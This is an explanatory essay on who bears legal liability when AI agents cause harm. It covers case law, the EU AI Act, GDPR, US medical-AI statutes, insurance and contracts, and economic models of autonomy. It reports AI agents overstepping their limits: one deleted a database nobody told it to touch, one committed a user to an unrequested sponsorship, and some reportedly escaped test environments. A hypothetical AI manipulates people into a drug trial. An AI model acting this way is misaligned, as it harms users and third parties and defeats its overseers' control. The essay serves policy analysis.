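Records of warnings can be used to argue that a company consciously disregarded a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was dangerous. If nobody had opened 40 alerts about payments to strangers in an AI agent's monitoring log, a claimant's lawyer could also argue conscious disregard. Google's failure to check its summary after the publisher complained also counted against it in Munich.

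American courts often let jurors hear that a company broke its own rules, but those rules do not by themselves set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual tended to show what the store recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may aim higher than the law requires and should not be penalised for it. If a bank promises two approvals for every large payment and skips one, the claimant therefore has useful evidence but will not necessarily win.

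Supervising as little as possible and writing nothing down would usually be a mistake, even if these rules alone seem to favor it, because the absence of a cheap safeguard is also evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be careless and found the tugs unseaworthy without them. A claimant could make the same argument about an AI agent that can empty an account without anyone's approval. A deployer without logs also cannot prove that its agent behaved properly, and Yao wants courts to draw conclusions against whoever should have kept them. American evidence law removes one of the worst incentives to avoid adding safeguards, because if a company adds an approval step after an accident, a claimant generally cannot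 use that step to prove that the company was negligent before.

Under the exposure formula, supervision that catches a share d of the harm increases a company's liability only if the company's share of the remaining loss rises by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − d). The insurer's AI agent causes $500,000 of harm a year when no one reviews its work, and the insurer pays half, or $250,000. If supervising the agent makes the insurer liable for the whole loss, it pays $200,000 with reviewers who catch 60% of the harm, before counting their wages. With reviewers who catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it pays $432,000. Supervision is therefore most likely to increase exposure when it works badly, and punitive damages for ignored warnings would add to the total.

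### The "reasonable agent" standard

Yao proposes a more definite test of whether a developer took enough care. Under the "Reasonable Agent Standard", an AI agent must do four things:

- describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it
- show its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice
- check periodically that it is still pursuing what the user asked for
- keep records that nobody can secretly alter

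An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.

The standard works especially well in one of Yao's cases. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A confirmation step would have held the offer until morning, when he could have refused it in a few seconds. Because he had asked for access and not for a sponsorship, Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment unchecked.

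The confirmation rule would be less effective for a user who sees many prompts. Almost every email affects a third party, so an office agent that followed the definition literally might ask for confirmation dozens of times a day. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming and that the standard needs testing on real people.

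The description the user confirms can also be wrong. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database was working on what it had identified as a problem in the staging environment. If it had asked to delete a staging volume, an engineer might well have agreed. The confirmation would have to come from software that could check what the volume contained, as in the access checks Wu and Gong built.

Yao considers it an advantage that a court could apply the standard by inspecting the system, without judging the quality of an AI's decisions. A judge can see whether a confirmation step exists, but that reveals little about how many harmful actions the step stops. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Yet an agent that relied only on the classifier would not meet the letter of the confirmation rule, while one that relied only on confirmation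 prompts would. The developer of the prompt-based agent could then cite the user's click to argue that the user was partly to blame.

Yao limits this argument by holding that users who knowingly switch on an autonomous mode take on more of the responsibility only for the kinds of action they were specifically warned about. A similar limit could apply to confirmations, so that clicking "confirm" would count against a user only if the developer could show that people in that position usually catch the mistake. Developers could test this by planting errors among the confirmation prompts.

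## What do statutes, insurers and contracts ask for?

Yao's standard is only a proposal, but some laws already require a person to review an AI system's decisions. Other laws make that review less useful to a company as a defense in court. Insurers and software vendors also set conditions, which can affect a deployer's exposure as much as any statute.

### Laws that require supervision

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and pricing health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that books travel or answers refund requests usually falls under neither, so its deployer doesn't have to provide this oversight.

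Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (official text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Developers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

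Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A recruiter who must approve 2,000 of an AI's rejections a day, and who needs a manager's permission to reverse one, would have neither the support nor the authority required. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

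Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per case. A regulator can easily check whether a manual warns reviewers about automation bias, but not whether the warning works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers and so not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on approval prompts support this criticism. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and a warning in a manual would not have reduced the number of prompts.

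The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can block a false match, so the rule avoids the weakness of majority voting, but it doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone. Police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, are exempt where the requirement is legally considered disproportionate.

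None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that would assess compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers the parts of the Act that contain both articles.

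Once the duties apply, companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have made compensation claims easier. Someone harmed by a badly supervised system will therefore have to sue under other laws.

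One of those laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that lets an AI reject mortgage applications needs to fit one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

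Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on each rejection. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a loan. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee merely follows it.

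The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for financial and emotional harm. The rejected mortgage applicant may therefore have a claim even where negligence law offers none, but must prove that the breach caused an actual loss.

Several US states reserve some medical decisions for clinicians. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do so. Texas has had a similar ban since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity personally and exercise independent judgement.

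California's law limits what the AI may decide as well as requiring supervision, since the AI may approve treatment but not deny it. This asymmetry makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. Like the AI Act, though, the law sets no minimum time for the physician's decision. In Arizona, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would have trouble showing independent judgement, but a patient would first have to obtain the records.

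Under a law Illinois passed in August 2025, a licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. It may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Utah, by contrast, has suspended its usual prescription rules for Doctronic and similar pilots.

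Breaking laws like these can also affect a private lawsuit. In many American states, violating a safety statute can count as negligence in itself if the legislature wanted to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient harmed by an AI's unlawful denial might then not have to show what a reasonable insurer would have done.

### The exemption for software that doctors can check

The FDA normally regulates software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment as a medical device. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. In slides presented in March, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out four conditions:

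- the software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace it
- it lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software

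To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the vendor state the software's purpose and the information it needs. The vendor should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical tests. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are unknown. The agency also warns against overloading the reader, so a vendor should put the most important information first.

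Time pressure can lead the FDA to regulate software as a device, because the agency considers automation bias more likely when a doctor has no time to look at anything else. In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted trouble in the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device.

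The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Strictly, a program that names one antibiotic instead of listing several does not qualify for exemption from the device rules, because the FDA regards a specific answer as directing the doctor. But the agency now says it will not enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It could reverse that policy without a new statute.

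The exemption covers programs designed to let doctors check their output, and a vendor can qualify even if doctors never open the explanation of how its antibiotic program works. A program that gives a single answer may also make a doctor less likely to consider alternatives, though the FDA's examples assume that the professional will review, revise and finalise what the program produces.

Most of the AI systems in the studies of radiologists analyse images, so they would not qualify however carefully the radiologists checked their output. An AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician would not qualify either, because nobody is there to review its reasoning. Doctronic makes a different argument, that its AI is practising medicine.

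A vendor that qualifies for the exemption avoids the cost of FDA review and the risk of penalties for selling an unapproved device, but patients can still sue. The vendor can also lose a defence, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had been through the FDA's most demanding approval process. Few AI products go through that process, so most vendors lose little by being exempt.

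### Laws that limit supervision as a defence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects, so a developer cannot avoid liability by proving that it monitored its system carefully. A system is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect". A prescribing agent able to order ten times the maximum dose could well fail this test.

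Under the directive, a reviewer's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a nurse approves an overdose recommended by an AI, and both the software defect and the nurse's mistake contributed to the injury, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a share from the hospital. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so a driver hurt while ignoring the road could receive less, but the driver's mistake could not reduce a bystander's award. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only a third of the compensatory damages because the jury blamed the driver for the rest.

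The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a developer whose high-risk system cannot be stopped safely may face this presumption as well as a fine. Either way, the company can try to prove that the product was safe.

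The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS or its car-rental customers. It also does not usually apply to a deployer that neither made nor substantially modified the system. However, a hospital that bought an AI system and supervised it badly would still face an ordinary negligence claim.

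California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, removes a different defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* fairly describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The claimant must still prove negligence or a defect, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that another person or company was at fault.

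California law stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, but they can still blame the person who was supposed to supervise it. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster after an employee approves the transfer. Blaming the employee would not help the bank, because employers are liable for what their staff do at work. But the company that sold the agent can still blame the employee for approving the transfer.

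### The FTC chairman's remarks on agents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected language that treats AI agents as people, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story".

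These were spoken remarks, not a rule, and Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits were enforced. That is sensible advice, but no FTC regulation requires it. The comparison with a tool fits a company that tells its agent to post fake reviews better than it fits PocketOS, whose agent deleted a database that nobody had told it to touch. A dispute over that deletion would be about whether the companies involved had taken reasonable precautions.

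Ferguson has been reluctant to act before harm occurs. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the order after he became chairman. Days after his September remarks, the press reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. The investigation reportedly covers how they control agents and several incidents in which agents got out of test environments. Even if the FTC finds a violation, it may struggle to recover money for victims, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision restricted its power to do so.

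Other federal law may be harder to apply to AI agents. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are a poor fit for agents, because the main statute punishes a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. A company whose agent breaks into another firm's systems while pursuing a harmless task may not have intended the break-in. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that existing law covers such agents. Congress was drafting bills in October.

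### What insurers exclude

Most businesses bought their liability insurance before AI agents were a concern, and many policies do not mention AI. Such a policy may cover an AI system's mistakes because it does not exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some are now removing it.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers physical injury, property damage and certain other harms, including defamation. One form excludes all of these if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower form excludes only those other harms. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured him, the broad form would exclude the claim but the narrow one would not. If the chatbot falsely called a local publisher a fraud, both forms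 would exclude the claim.

These exclusions depend on what caused the harm, regardless of how well the company supervised the system. Having an employee read every answer would not in itself preserve the shop's cover, though the shop might argue that the employee's approval, and not the AI, was the real cause. The forms are also optional, so we can't tell from them how many businesses have lost cover.

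W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for insurance that covers company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, and its examples include inadequate AI policies, procedures or training. A company with this exclusion would be uninsured against a claim that it had supervised its agent negligently, even if the claim proved false and the company had to pay only legal fees.

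### What AI insurance covers and demands

Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance against AI underperformance since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies can pay when a system performs worse than an agreed standard. If a claims agent was 95% accurate in tests and fell to 85%, the deployer might be able to recover the resulting losses. But the original 5% error rate would not count as a decline, so a deployer that wants cover for ordinary mistakes needs a policy that pays for those too.

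To price this cover, an insurer has to know how the system performs and what limits it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, has published AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. The requirements include technical limits on unsafe tool requests, a way to flag high-risk outputs for human review, activity logs and regular testing by outsiders. A deployer can check its own agent against them.

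Meeting the AIUC-1 standard shows that a company has certain controls, but its insurance policy determines which losses the insurer will pay, up to what amount and with what exceptions. Vendors also advertise that certified or insured agents are safer. That claim is unproven until someone compares their losses with those of similar agents without the certificate, and insurers have had little time to collect such data.

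A company's statements to its insurer about supervision can determine whether it is covered. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as though it had never existed.

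An insurer might likewise refuse to pay a claim if a company had told it that "a person approves every payment over $10,000" but later let its agent make those payments automatically, or if the agent could bypass the approval step. A deployer should therefore promise only the controls that its software enforces, and tell the insurer before moving to a new stage of autonomy.

Doctronic's malpractice insurance is a rare case of a policy covering a system that makes clinical decisions itself. Ordinary malpractice insurance covers licensed professionals, so it might not apply to a prescription that no doctor wrote. In January 2026 Politico reported that Doctronic had obtained a policy that covers its AI and would hold it to the same level of responsibility as a doctor.

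A patient can learn little from that description about what the policy would pay, because it omits the maximum payout, the exclusions and the conditions. The most important condition would be whether the cover continues when physicians stop approving renewals in advance, because the insurer may have set its price while they were still approving them. The policy also covers Doctronic's liability, not the patient's injury, so a patient would have to show that Doctronic was liable, or persuade it to settle, before the insurer paid anything.

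### How contracts assign review to the customer

AI vendors usually make the customer responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024 tell users to evaluate output before relying on it, "including using human review as appropriate". For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the AI's advice or decision before it becomes final.

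These clauses can reduce harm if customers follow them, but they also help the vendor if customers don't. Suppose a clinic's contract requires a nurse to read each message an AI writes, but the clinic lets the AI send advice straight to patients. If the advice is dangerous, the vendor can say that the clinic broke the contract, and the patient can use the same clause as evidence that the clinic knew review was necessary.

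Vendors also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's 2024 terms limited its liability to the larger of $100 and the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Caps based on fees are also common in business software, and they bear no relation to the harm a system can do. Under a cap of one year's fees, a company that pays $24,000 a year for an agent and loses $1 million when the agent pays the wrong supplier could recover at most $24,000 from the vendor.

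Several AI vendors promise to cover business customers' losses from copyright claims over what their systems produce, often only if the customer keeps certain safeguards in place. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to use the content filters and other protections in its products. Such a promise, called an indemnity, gives customers a financial reason to keep these restrictions on, but it doesn't cover other harms, such as a wrong drug dose or a deleted database.

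Indemnities also run from customer to vendor. Suppose the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor for any claim over the AI's advice, and a patient suffers $900,000 of harm. A court holds the clinic and the vendor each responsible for half. The vendor pays the patient $450,000 and demands the same amount from the clinic, which then bears the whole $900,000. If the clinic has only $600,000, it can pay the patient its half and the vendor $150,000, and the vendor bears the remaining $300,000. Many American courts would also refuse to make the clinic pay for the vendor's own negligence unless the contract said so clearly.

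The patient's claim is worth $900,000 throughout, because a contract between two companies cannot remove the rights of someone who is not a party to it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as warning that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

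Patients who click "I agree" do have a contract, and Doctronic's originally included a $200 liability cap. The revised Product Liability Directive prohibits such caps for the claims it covers, because it bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

A deployer that relies on its users to approve an agent's actions may also need permission from the companies whose systems the agent enters. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent from doing so. PYMNTS reports that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access. The case had gone to a federal appeals court by June.

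| Rule or document | Control it requires | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | competent people who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | fines, but no right to compensation under the Act |
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | a meaningful human role in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | fines and compensation, including for financial loss |
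| California, Texas and Arizona laws on medical necessity (in force) | a clinician must decide to deny care | a breach may help a patient prove negligence |
| Illinois law on therapy (in force) | a licensed professional must make therapeutic decisions | fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| FDA exemption (in force) | information that lets a professional review the basis of a recommendation | no device regulation, but patients can still sue |
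| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | the safety people are entitled to expect | the manufacturer is strictly liable, and a reviewer's mistake does not reduce what it owes the victim |
| California's AB 316 (in force) | none | defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy, but can blame other people |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (in force) | none specific to agents, though the chairman stresses audit trails | the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices |
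| Insurers' AI exclusions (optional) | none, and good supervision does not restore cover | the company pays for excluded losses itself |
| Dedicated AI insurance | often testing, limits on tools, logs and human review | the insurer pays within the policy's terms |
| Vendor contracts | the customer reviews the output | losses move between the parties, but strangers keep their claims |

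## Does liability lead firms to choose the right amount of autonomy?

Laws, policies and contracts that determine who pays when an AI system causes harm also influence what firms build, including how much a system does without a person. Economists study this influence with models in which each party does what is best for itself. In these models, the right amount of autonomy is the one that minimizes the total cost to everyone, including harm, human effort and development. Firms choose too little autonomy in one recent model and too much in another. A third model addresses who should pay when a person could have checked the AI's advice.

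### Users who stop paying attention

As a partly self-driving car improves, it hands control back to the driver less often, and the driver is less ready when it does. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, build a model on this assumption. A single manufacturer chooses how autonomous to make its system and what to charge, and harm occurs only when the user has to step in. They illustrate it with these numbers:

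| Autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | User's effort each time | Expected harm each time | Development cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The total for low autonomy, for example, is 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41. High autonomy is best for society and cuts expected harm from 10 to 6 (0.2 × 30). Low autonomy raises expected harm to 12 (0.6 × 20) and is worth having only because it saves effort.

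A quarter of users are "naive", meaning they ignore the harm their inattention can cause. They pay only for the effort they save, which is worth 16 with low autonomy and 32 with high. If the manufacturer has no liability and charges these prices to sell to everyone, it earns 16 − 5 = 11 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 = 7 from high, so it chooses low. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm and earns −1 from low autonomy and 1 from high, so it chooses high. Naive buyers won't pay extra for safety, so the manufacturer gains nothing from the safety of high autonomy unless it is liable for the harm.

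The figure of 11 is slightly too high. When users bear the harm, those who know their limits would pay at most 14 for a low-autonomy system, because it makes accidents costlier for them. The manufacturer would earn 9, still more than 7.

A drawback of strict liability is that the manufacturer can earn more by raising its price and selling to fewer users. Users who know their limits would pay 42 for high autonomy, since it saves them 32 in effort and the 10 in harm that they would bear without the system. At that price the manufacturer loses the naive quarter of users but earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that policymakers face a trade-off, because more liability for the manufacturer can produce a more autonomous system, but fewer people may buy it, or the manufacturer may not develop it at all.

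Their example omits an option that makes strict liability look even worse than they suggest. The manufacturer could sell the low-autonomy system for 26 to only the users who know their limits, and earn 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5. This is its most profitable choice under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore raise the social cost to 44.5, from 41 under no liability.

Splitting the liability doesn't help in this example. If the manufacturer sets a price at which everyone buys, it prefers high autonomy only when it bears more than two-thirds of the harm. But once it bears more than about 46%, it earns more by selling the low-autonomy system to fewer people. In the general model too, liability increases autonomy only while the manufacturer sells to everyone.

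Informing users would work better here. If all users knew their limits, the manufacturer would earn 11 from high autonomy and 9 from low under any liability rule, because buyers would pay to avoid harm. Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who all know their limits and can stay alert if they make an effort. In that case, the best rule is to make users bear all the liability, because this gives them the most reason to watch the system. This result depends on people being able to stay alert, which the experiments on rare errors give reason to doubt.

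### Experts who can check the advice

A doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an AI can follow it at once or take time to verify it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether the expert (here, the doctor) or the AI's developer should be liable if the advice is wrong. In their model, the expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery, that badly harms some patients.

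Suppose that surgery would harm 30% of patients (q = 0.3) and that the AI's information is sound 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8). When the information is sound, the advice is right. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. Out of 1,000 patients, 700 are suitable for surgery. The AI recommends it for 630 of them, 560 on sound information and 70 by luck. Of the 300 unsuitable patients, the AI hallucinates about 60 and recommends surgery for half of those, or 30. The chance that a patient is unsuitable despite a favourable recommendation is therefore 30 out of 660, or 4.5%. The general formula gives the same answer:

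q(1 − ρ) ÷ [(1 − q)(1 + ρ) + q(1 − ρ)] = 0.06 ÷ 1.32 = 4.5%

Whether the doctor should check depends on the stakes. De Chiara and colleagues use an example in which an operation is worth 4 to the doctor, but operating on an unsuitable patient causes 20 in harm to the patient and 4 in damage to the doctor's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Checking all 660 recommendations costs 132 and finds 80 of the 100 that are hallucinated. The doctor gives those 80 patients the safe treatment instead. This spares 24 unsuitable patients, avoiding a loss of 24 each, or 576 in total, but gives up 80 operations worth 320. After subtracting the cost of the checks, the net gain is 124.

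A doctor who is liable for the harm receives this gain and will check. If the developer is liable, the doctor risks only reputation. Avoiding 24 bad operations then saves the doctor 96, less than the 320 that the cancelled operations were worth. The doctor wouldn't check even if checking were free, so 30 patients would be harmed instead of 6. De Chiara and colleagues show that expert liability always gives the socially efficient incentive to check, because the expert then bears all the costs of the decision and receives all its benefits.

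Expert liability does not give the developer a reason to improve the AI. Buyers cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so they pay for the accuracy they expect, and investing more brings in no extra money. A developer that is free of liability therefore invests nothing beyond the technology already available. If the developer is liable, each hallucination it prevents may reduce the damages it has to pay.

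The table applies both rules to 1,000 patients, starting from 80% reliability and using the investment costs in De Chiara and colleagues' example.

| | Expert liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability after any investment | 80% | 89% |
| Does the expert check? | yes | no |
| Patients who have surgery | 580 | 679 |
| Patients harmed | 6 | 16 |
| Total value, after harm and costs | 2,044 | 2,188 |

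Developer liability creates more value, because more suitable patients have the operation and nobody spends time on checks, but it also harms more patients. The rule that economists call efficient therefore does not always cause the least harm, and a hospital or legislature that weighs injuries more heavily than missed operations could reasonably prefer expert liability here.

The better rule changes as the technology improves. With these numbers, expert liability creates more value when starting reliability is somewhat below 65%, because hallucinations are common and checking prevents a lot of harm. Above about 65%, the developer's improvements are worth more than the checks. Above about 89%, even a liable expert stops checking because errors are too rare to justify the time, so expert liability produces neither checks nor investment. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang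 and Shen, 2026) also finds that the best level of liability depends on accuracy. As accuracy rises, that level either falls steadily or rises and then falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

The case for developer liability is weaker if buyers can see how accurate a system is. The developer can then charge more for a better one, and De Chiara and colleagues show that expert liability leads to efficient checking and investment. Trustworthy public test results could therefore give developers some of the incentive to invest that liability would. For low-risk decisions, by contrast, the expert makes the same choices under either rule, so developer liability is better because it encourages investment.

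The assumed catch rate of 80% is high for a human reviewer. With the same stakes and an AI that is 80% reliable, checking is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 41% of hallucinations. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An expert who caught no more than that share of hallucinations would have no financial reason to check, even when liable for all the harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the expert to check, so in this case developer liability would do at least as well.

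### Losses larger than the firm

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the manufacturer can pay for any harm it causes, as can the developer and the expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider an AI product that can cause a disaster too large for it to be practical to make the firm pay in full. Both the product and its human users also cause ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua find that setting damages for the AI's ordinary accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy. This can benefit society even if it leads the firm to do less research and development.

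An example with invented figures shows how this can work. A firm with $500 million in assets is deciding whether to let its AI run chemical plants without a human operator. Each year, this would save $3 million, cause $600,000 more in ordinary damage, and create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The firm can lose only the $500 million it has, so its own expected loss from a disaster is $500,000 a year. It would therefore gain $1.9 million a year by removing the operator, while society as a whole would lose $7.6 million.

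If courts awarded six times the actual ordinary damage, the firm would pay an extra $3.6 million a year and would keep the operator. The AI's small accidents would serve as a proxy for the risk of disaster, because both increase when the AI does more by itself. A human operator's small accidents don't indicate the same extreme risk, which may explain why Hua (2024), in a seminar summary of the work, states that the best level of liability differs between AI and human users even when they cause identical losses.

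The right multiple depends on the chance of a disaster, which may be very hard to estimate. If that chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be only $10,000 a year, and sixfold damages would stop a change worth almost $2.4 million. A firm could also weaken the rule by putting the product in a subsidiary with few assets.

Weil, writing in Noema, suggests a more selective remedy. If an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts would make the firm pay for that risk as well as the harm. In one of his examples, an AI running a clinical trial of a dangerous drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. The remedy would spare firms whose accidents show no sign of wider danger. But a judge or jury would have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe, and a firm whose AI caused no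 such smaller harm before a disaster would never pay for the risk.

Research can also reduce the danger. Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can lead firms to choose efficient levels of autonomy and research if the research reduces the AI's risks in general. If the research targets only the extreme risk, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, presumably because the firm saves little by preventing a loss that it could never pay. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then work better. For the chemical firm, this might mean a rule against running the most dangerous plants without an operator. Unlike damages, such a rule works even if the firm has no money, provided someone enforces it.

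### More autonomy or less

The two models of autonomy give different results because they assume different things about what happens when the AI acts alone. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the AI does no harm until the user has to step in, so autonomy prevents accidents. A manufacturer that sells to everyone can't charge naive users for this safety, so without liability it provides too little autonomy. In Chen and Hua's model, autonomy can bring an extreme risk, and the firm pays for only a small part of it, so the firm may provide too much autonomy. Raising the manufacturer's liability can therefore increase autonomy in the first model and reduce it in the second.

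Which model fits better depends on the job. A robotaxi on familiar streets is closer to Obidzinski and Oytana's case, because human drivers crash often and even a terrible crash involves a limited number of people. An agent that controls a power grid or a bank's payments is closer to Chen and Hua's, because one mistake could cost more than the company is worth. The same organisation may have both kinds of work. A bank, for example, could reasonably want its AI to answer routine questions without supervision but not to change the payment system.

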